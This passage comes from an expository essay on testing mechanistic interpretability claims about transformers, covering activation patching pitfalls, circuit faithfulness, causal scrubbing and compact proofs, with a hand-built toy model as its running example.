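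Aswal and colleagues also note that a model may use its latent thoughts when they are present and rely on another route when they are missing. They looked for signs of this on the graph task by amplifying the parts of the thoughts to which the model's error was most sensitive, by factors of up to 100. In Coconut and the filler-token control, high amplification of these parts changed significantly more answers than amplifying random directions did. They conclude that use of latent thoughts is a matter of degree. This is a reasonable conclusion about what the thoughts can do, but the experiment is weaker evidence about what they do in a normal run, where nothing amplifies them like this.

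### Internal states that no input produces

Every intervention puts the model into a state it didn't reach by itself, and some of these states could never occur without intervention. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that this is common across a wide range of methods. Some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

In the hand-built model, two of the interventions have this problem. Deleting the contribution of the "6" gives a head output of −0.24 at the "+", and using the weights from "4 1 6 +" gives −0.04. No four-token input ending in "+" produces either value, because the head output there is at least 1.47 in magnitude if the input contains an even digit and exactly 0 if it doesn't. Patching the value at position 1 gives exactly the head output of the input "4 4 1 +", and masking the "6" gives almost exactly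 that of "4 + 1 +".

This does no harm here, because the rest of the model is linear. But the model that Mahajne and Moldwin trained has a feed-forward network after attention, and that network learned only from sums that actual sequences produced. We might learn little about its normal operation from its response to other sums. It is safer to patch in a value from a real run, or an average over real runs, as Gurnee and colleagues did in their line-breaking study.

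The kind of change in the output also matters. Almost any damage to a model can make the right answer less likely, but a specific wrong answer is harder to produce by accident. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" (small) with "grand" (big). Kamath and colleagues found that the heads linking the two ideas scored highly partly because of "opposite" features on the query side. When they suppressed these features, the model began to predict synonyms of "petit", such as "faible". One would expect this if the model still represented the word in question but no longer represented the need to reverse it.

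### The right answer through the wrong path

Sometimes a patch produces exactly the predicted answer through a part of the model that normal inputs never use. Suppose the residual stream of the hand-built model had two more coordinates at the "+":

- The third is 1 when the most recent even digit is 6 and −1 when it is 4, but nothing reads it.
- The fourth is 0 on every input. If it weren't, the output head would read it, with an entry of 4 in the row for "6" and −4 in the row for "4".

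Patching the third coordinate from "6 4 1 +" into "4 6 1 +" changes nothing, because nothing reads it. Patching the fourth changes nothing either, because it is 0 in both runs. Now suppose someone patches along the diagonal direction between them, d = (1, 1)/√2. In these two coordinates, the original run is at (1, 0) and the other run is at (−1, 0). Their components along d are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the patch moves the original run by −√2 along d:

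(1, 0) − √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, −1)

The fourth coordinate is now −1, which lowers the logit difference by 8, from 6.08 to −1.92, so the model answers 4. Half of the direction stores the digit without affecting the answer, and the other half affects the answer but never varies. The model would also answer 4 if this direction stored the digit and the model used it.

Makelov and colleagues built a case like this in 2023, and Wu and colleagues disputed how often it happens in practice. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested for it by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways do nothing on any of the test prompts but can become active when an intervention pushes the model into an unusual state. Liu and Chen could tell exactly which successes depended on the pathways by switching them off and repeating an intervention.

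Some methods train a direction to patch, keeping whichever direction best produces the desired answer. In tests of such a method with planted pathways, one task was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". For the three types of planted pathway that caused visibly unusual activity in single neurons, 81 to 100% of the method's successful patches got most of their effect from the planted pathways. This makes sense, because the training rewards a direction for changing the answer, regardless of how it does so.

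Rejecting patches that move the stream far from its normal values may not remove the misleading successes. On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen found that two common measures of this distance were worse than chance at identifying them. A better check was to rerun the patched model while keeping later neurons within the range they have in normal runs with the same answer. If the patch then loses much of its effect, it probably depended on unusual activity. This check worked well when single neurons left their normal range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of their values was unusual.

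With no planted pathways, the problem seemed rare in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, where at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one version of the method on a grammar task. The check can miss unusual combinations, so the true rates could be higher. The risk is greatest when a search chooses the direction. Patching a complete value or head output from another run, as in the table above, doesn't require choosing a direction.

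### When other heads take over

Ablation can also make a component seem less important than it was, because other components make up for the loss. In the simplest case, the component has a duplicate. If the hand-built model had a second head identical to the first, removing either one would lower the probability of 6 only from 0.9998 to 0.9935, while removing both would lower it to 0.479. Testing one head at a time would suggest that neither matters much, although the model needs at least one of them. Kadem and Zheng note that such redundancy violates the common assumption that removing a component has the same effect whatever else is present.

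In a deeper model, a later head may also change its behavior in response to the intervention. Kamath and colleagues suspect that this is why they had to steer as many as 3 to 10% of the heads in the "Aunt Sally" test. When one head stops attending to "Sally", another in a later layer may start to, although it didn't in the original run. Their suspicion is supported by a second test, in which they kept the attention patterns of all the other heads fixed at their original values and needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect.

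The choice between the two versions depends on the claim being tested. Fixing the other heads' attention patterns suits a claim such as "these heads copied the name", because the experiment then measures what the chosen heads did in the original run. If the claim is "the model can't answer without these heads", the other heads need to be free to respond to the change. The drawback of fixing the patterns is that the other heads then use attention weights computed from the original residual stream, which the experiment has altered.

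### Several explanations can pass the same test

Even if an intervention uses realistic values, allows for backup heads and gives the predicted result, other explanations might also fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for alternatives in networks small enough that they could list every candidate.

Their first example computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. One can calculate this as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The two procedures always give the same output, but their intermediate steps differ, so saying that the network uses one is a different claim from saying that it uses the other.

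The network had two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues first removed parts of it and kept every subnetwork that still computed XOR perfectly. They found 85, which on average each allowed 536 consistent ways of labelling the units as logical operations. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, they used a form of patching in which they changed an intermediate step in the algorithm and made the corresponding change in the network. A match was perfect if both gave the same output every time. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm.

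The result held for other networks trained on various logical operations, fewer than 2% of which had exactly one perfect match. The median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several operations at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left fewer spare units.

These are all tiny feed-forward networks, and it isn't clear how far the numbers carry over to transformers. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid subnetworks in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network and justify whatever it leaves out. They also consider that a unique explanation may not be necessary, as long as the one we have is good enough for prediction and control.

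The hand-built model has a small version of this problem. For "4 6 1 +", the head might copy the most recent even digit, or it might take a vote among the even digits that gives later ones more weight. Under both accounts, hiding the "6" should change the answer to 4, and so should replacing its value with that of a "4". Both tests do change the answer to 4, so they can't show which account is right.

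Deleting the contribution of the "4" tests whether the head only copies the "6" or takes a vote. If it only copies, the deletion should have no effect, but if it takes a vote, 6's lead should grow. The logit difference rises from 6.08 to 7.03, which favours the voting account. The model's answer is 6 either way, so recording only its answers would have missed this effect.

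## From one sequence to the rest of the inputs

The trace of 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 + matched the prediction at every step. That doesn't establish that the head always finds the most recent even number, because almost all the other inputs are still untested. A single failed step on any valid input would refute the claim.

The hand-built model passed every step on "4 6 1 +" and failed on "4 1 1 1 1 1 1 +", so its head doesn't always score the most recent even digit highest. But one counterexample doesn't show how often the claim fails, or whether a weaker claim is true. Answering those questions requires testing more inputs, and it helps to know how many possible inputs there are.

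### Counting the inputs

Mahajne and Moldwin's model reads at most eight tokens. If the last one is a "+", each of the other seven can be any of 12 tokens, which gives 12^7 = 35,831,808 full windows. Of these, 6^7 = 279,936 contain only odd numbers and "+" signs, so they don't contain an answer under the rule. That leaves 35,551,872 windows to test. (Shorter inputs that end in "+" add at most another 3.3 million.) The model is small enough that it could be run on all of them.

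Some of these windows cannot occur in the training data. In a valid sequence, the token after a "+" is the most recent even number, so a window that begins 4 + 9 breaks the rule. Only 23,800,038 windows obey it. An error on one of the other 11.8 million would refute a claim about all inputs but not a claim about the task, so a report should give the two error rates separately.

The hand-built model has only 64 four-token inputs that end in "+", and 56 of them contain an even digit. All 56 pass every prediction. With eight tokens, 16,256 inputs have a required answer, and the results are less tidy:

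| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent even digit has the highest score | 14,802 | 894 | 15,696 |
| Another token scores as high or higher | 544 | 16 | 560 |
| Total | 15,346 | 910 | 16,256 |

The model is wrong on 5.6% of these inputs, although it got all the four-token ones right. The table also shows why a tester should score every step. Someone who recorded only the answers would count 544 inputs as successes even though the head didn't do what the hypothesis predicts on them.

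### What a random sample can show

Enumeration is impossible for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 prompts that are just ten tokens long. The usual alternative is to test a random sample. If the account fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures among n independent ones is

(1 − p)^n

If an account fails on 1% of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 random inputs is 4.9%. So if 300 random inputs produce no failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 inputs with no failures. A single failure among the 300 would refute the claim that the account holds for every input, but would
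raise the limit on the failure rate only to about 1.6%.

These limits apply only to the distribution that produced the sample. In Mahajne and Moldwin's training data, each token that isn't forced by the rule has a 32% chance of being odd. Once a sequence is under way, about 68% of "+" signs therefore come directly after the even number the model has to retrieve. A model that just copied the previous token would get more than two thirds of these cases right.

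In the hardest cases, the even number is at the far end of the window, with six odd numbers between it and the "+". Only about 7 in 10,000 "+" signs are like this, so a random sample of 300 "+" signs has an 81% chance of containing none of them. Failing on every one would raise a model's overall error rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, which is compatible with the near-zero rate that Mahajne and Moldwin report.

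### Choosing inputs deliberately

A good test set therefore needs inputs that a random sample would probably miss. These are some for the plus-last-even model:

| Input | Predicted answer | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 1 3 5 7 9 1 + | 8 | Longest possible gap |
| 6 6 6 6 6 6 2 + | 2 | Many copies of a competing number |
| 10 8 6 4 2 0 1 + | 0 | "Most recent" and "largest" disagree |
| 4 1 + 4 6 9 3 + | 6 | Differs from the published sequence in one irrelevant token |
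| 4 + | 4 | Very short input |

The fourth row and the published sequence are a minimal pair, meaning they differ in only one place, and the answer should be the same for both. The earlier change from 9 to 2 also made a minimal pair, but there the answer should change. Both kinds are useful because a model that ignored its input would pass any test in which the answer should stay the same.

The second row is there because the hand-built model fails on similar inputs. Repetition is a natural weak point for attention because many small weights can add up to more than a single large weight. Nobody has reported whether the trained model has the same problem.

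Testing more inputs doesn't show whether another training run would produce the same algorithm. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) interpreted one small transformer in detail, then checked summary measurements on all 151 models they had trained from different random seeds. All of them behaved similarly. By the formula above, 151 successes and no failures would put the share of seeds that behave differently below about 2% for that architecture and training procedure. Mahajne and Moldwin's model trains quickly, so training it from a few dozen more seeds would take little time.

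### Making the model err on purpose

A correct account of a model should let us build inputs on which the model makes mistakes. Gurnee and colleagues built such inputs in their study of line breaks and called them "visual illusions".

Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks line length partly with attention heads that attend from one line break to the previous one. The researchers found that, in other kinds of text, these heads sometimes attend to "@@" instead. In code diffs, this string marks a place where it would make sense to restart the count. The researchers therefore expected "@@" in ordinary prose to draw the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupt the model's estimate of line length.

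The researchers inserted "@@" into the prompt from their earlier interventions without changing the line length. The model had originally given a line break a probability of 0.79. With "@@" in the text, the heads split their attention between it and the previous line break, and the insertion disrupted the prediction.

Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions, half of them a repeated character, because almost any nonsense might disturb a prediction. Most had a moderate effect and usually left the line break as the top prediction. A few had a large effect, including ">>", "}}" and "||" as well as "@@", and most of these look like code or delimiters. The strings that most disrupted the heads' attention also tended to change the prediction most. The illusion also worked when the researchers asked the model directly which of two lines was shorter.

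This is stronger evidence than another successful line break would have been, because someone without the account would have had little reason to try "@@". It doesn't show that distraction is the only cause, since the relationship across the 180 strings is a correlation. To test that, one could hold the heads' attention at its original values with "@@" in the prompt and see whether the line break returns.

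### Looking at a head across ordinary text

The "@@" discovery came from looking beyond the task under study. Luger and colleagues' tool, HeadVis, makes this easier. One of the first heads they examined with it was a line-width head from the line-breaking study.

Besides measuring lines, this head turned out to connect the two tokens of a year and to attend from the end of a long word to its beginning, as in "interpret" and "ability". The researchers then took the pairs of tokens for which the head wrote the longest vectors and applied PCA to its queries, keys and outputs. All three plots separated the three behaviors. The original account of the head was right about line breaks but left out the other two behaviors.

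One of the heads that fetch the letter of the right multiple-choice answer also responds to other kinds of text. The texts that activated it most included sentiment classification and dialogue but no multiple-choice questions, and in each case the head seemed to copy whatever the model had marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single general behavior rather than several separate ones, but they examined only a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to test.

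A purpose-built test set can also make an account look better than it is. Luger and colleagues suspected that the head behind the "Ivory Coast" example picks out places that don't belong with others. They generated 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, although one is somewhere else. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. But in ordinary text, many of the head's strongest examples didn't clearly fit this pattern, and some weren't about places at all. They concluded that they had isolated only part of what the head does with places.

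### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Any account of a large model leaves something out, and what it leaves out may not matter on familiar inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this on small transformers they had trained to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They replaced the queries and keys in the second layer with simpler versions and ran the simplified models. In one case, they projected the queries and keys onto the few directions in which they varied most, as one might do to plot them.

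A simplified version of the model that kept only four dimensions made almost the same predictions as the original when the string's pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. The discarded dimensions had seemed unimportant only because strings with familiar patterns were easy enough to handle without them.

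In another simplification, Friedman and colleagues gave all the attention to the highest-scoring key. The simplified model matched the original closely except on strings with deeper nesting than in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better. Someone who described the head as attending to one bracket would therefore have predicted too few errors on those strings.

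Similar gaps appeared in models trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gaps were larger for closing brackets and repeated names than for spaces and keywords, which the models can often predict from nearby text.

### Does one account cover every prompt?

Researchers studying larger models often look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that reproduces the model's behavior on a task when everything outside the set takes its values from another prompt. Faithfulness measures how much of that behavior the circuit reproduces, where 1 means all of it and 0 means none.

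An average over many prompts can hide bad failures. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) looked for the worst cases of three published circuits and found that two of them could produce very different outputs from the full model's, even on prompts from the original task. One of the two, a circuit for the John-and-Mary test, did badly in romantic contexts. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the same circuit on prompts that repeat the correct name. The circuit was almost always right and the full model was not, so the circuit fails as an account of how the model handles those prompts.

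Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and compared 136 pairs of circuits across three models. Both circuits worked on each other's prompts in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs only one of the two did, and in 7 pairs neither did. In one of the largest drops, Qwen2.5-7B's circuit for looking up the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on prompts asking for that item but 0.27 on prompts asking for the eighth.

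High faithfulness doesn't guarantee that a circuit describes a single mechanism. When Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic with list lookups, the search returned one circuit with faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on lookups. The circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on lookups, and the one found on lookups alone scored 0.12 on arithmetic. The mixed circuit therefore seems to combine two mechanisms.

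Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, they argue that a complete circuit for a task may be out of reach, since the task can be worded in countless ways. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested whether GPT-2 Small matches verbs to their subjects. The circuits fell into two groups that shared almost no connections, according to the wording of the prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) used a different method and also found that circuits for individual prompts cluster by format.

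But two circuits can look different and still do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, searched for circuits that copy a repeated sequence, using common tokens in some searches and rare ones in others. The 75 circuits they found differed in structure, even when they repeated a search with tokens of the same frequency. Yet in every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. The researchers also trained models that used different components for two rules, and their method detected that difference.

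Little overlap between circuits is therefore weak evidence that the mechanisms differ. Rai and colleagues provide better evidence because they ran each circuit on the other's prompts. The two results are compatible, since Makou and colleagues changed only how common the tokens were, while Rai and colleagues changed the prompts much more. For the plus-last-even model, this suggests comparing what the head does in different sequences instead of checking whether the plots look alike.

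Makou and colleagues warn that some tests score a circuit while keeping every outgoing connection of the chosen components, not just the connections the search selected. This made circuits seem up to 85 percentage points more accurate.

### Causal scrubbing

Activation patching usually makes one replacement at a time. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced in 2022, makes all the replacements that a hypothesis allows, at once and over many inputs. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation. The procedure is:

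1. Write the hypothesis as a diagram of intermediate quantities, such as "the string starts with an opening parenthesis", and match each quantity to a part of the model.
2. Choose an input at random and begin at the output.
3. For each part that matters according to the hypothesis, choose another random input on which the matching quantity has the same value, and use the part's activation from there. Do the same for whatever feeds into that part.
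4. For everything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, use activations from any random input.
5. Repeat this many times and compare the average performance with the original model's.

If the hypothesis is right, performance should hardly change, because the replacements preserve all the information that matters.

Redwood Research first applied this to a small transformer that decides whether parentheses balance. On their scale, 100% is the original model's performance and 0% is its performance with shuffled labels. One version of their hypothesis, which specified what two of the heads depend on, recovered 88%. A version that also specified what a third head depends on recovered 72%. A more specific hypothesis allows more replacements, which give more chances to expose a mistake. Here, a single run could draw on up to 51 different inputs.

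They also tested a popular account of induction heads, which continue repeated text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. That account recovered only 35% of the performance. A revised account, which allowed the head to match three tokens in a row and to receive information by several other paths, recovered 86%.

A good score can still be misleading. The hand-built model wrongly answers 6 on "1 1 1 1 6 6 4 +", where two "6"s outweigh the "4". If the hypothesis is that only the most recent even digit matters, scrubbing would replace the values at all the other positions with values from random inputs. Two "6"s would rarely end up side by side, so the scrubbed model would answer 4 about 94% of the time. The hypothesis would then seem to explain a correct answer that the original model doesn't give. Comparing the scrubbed and original models input by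 input would reveal the mistake, but comparing averages might not.

Redwood Research describes related problems. A hypothesis can omit a component that worsens the model's performance and so appear to explain more than it does. The method also can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. One author later wrote that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret the scores, and that the method's negative results helped convince the team to stop working on interpretability.

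### Compact proofs

Sampling and scrubbing give estimates, but an account of the weights can give a guarantee if the model is small enough, and the guarantee for the hand-built model is short.

Take a "+" at position i. For each step back from the most recent even digit, an even digit's score falls by g = 3.2 − 0.4i. An even digit d places further back therefore gets e^(−gd) times as much weight. In the worst case, every earlier position holds the other even digit, and their combined weight, relative to that of the most recent one, is less than

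e^(−g) + e^(−2g) + e^(−3g) + … = 1 / (e^g − 1)

This is below 1 whenever g is above 0.693, as it is at every position up to 6. The "1"s and "+" signs have values of zero, so they can't change which even digit wins. We can therefore conclude, without running the model, that it is right on every input that contains an even digit and has its final "+" at position 6 or earlier.

At position 7, g is only 0.4 and the argument fails, but a weaker one still works. A single competing digit has at most 0.67 times the weight of the most recent digit, so an error requires at least two competing digits. Of the 16,256 eight-token inputs with an answer, 10,206 have fewer than two, which guarantees an accuracy of at least 62.8%. The true accuracy is 94.4%. The guarantee is lower because the argument is crude, and a longer argument could close the gap.

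Gross and colleagues study this trade-off in transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers have one attention head and no feed-forward network. A compact proof of this kind consists of a program that takes the model's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number is never higher than the model's accuracy over all possible inputs.

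The researchers wrote 102 such proofs with different amounts of detail about how the model works. Wherever a proof didn't use an understanding of some part, it had to assume the values that would do the most damage. These are three of the results, averaged over the 151 seeds:

| Method | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 0.9992 | 2^47 |
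| Treat attention, copying and the direct path separately | 0.9531 | 2^25 |
| Also use the account of what each does | 0.702 | 2^21 |

The second method relies on a property of these one-layer models. If the model is right on certain simpler sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on the sequence they were derived from. This cuts the number of operations by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

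The third method uses what the researchers had learned about the head. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, and the head copies what it attends to. Using this description makes the proof shorter still, but the bound has to allow for the worst possible values of the parts that don't quite fit it. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was better for models that fitted the description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* therefore recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations, with accuracy measured by the tightness of the bound and simplicity by the length of the proof.

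The main obstacle is that small errors can compound. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst-case combined error was so large that the proof guaranteed nothing. The actual errors mostly don't combine that way, but the team had no short explanation of why.

They also had to write their proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to construct such proofs from a crosscoder, a network that describes the activity in many layers with one shared set of features. The method gives a useful guarantee for single feed-forward layers, but its errors are still too large to give one for a whole model. Much of the error comes from several features acting on the same neuron, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty for this. With the penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in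 one layer of a model that writes short stories preserved 63% of the performance that the full set of features recovered, compared with 10% without it.
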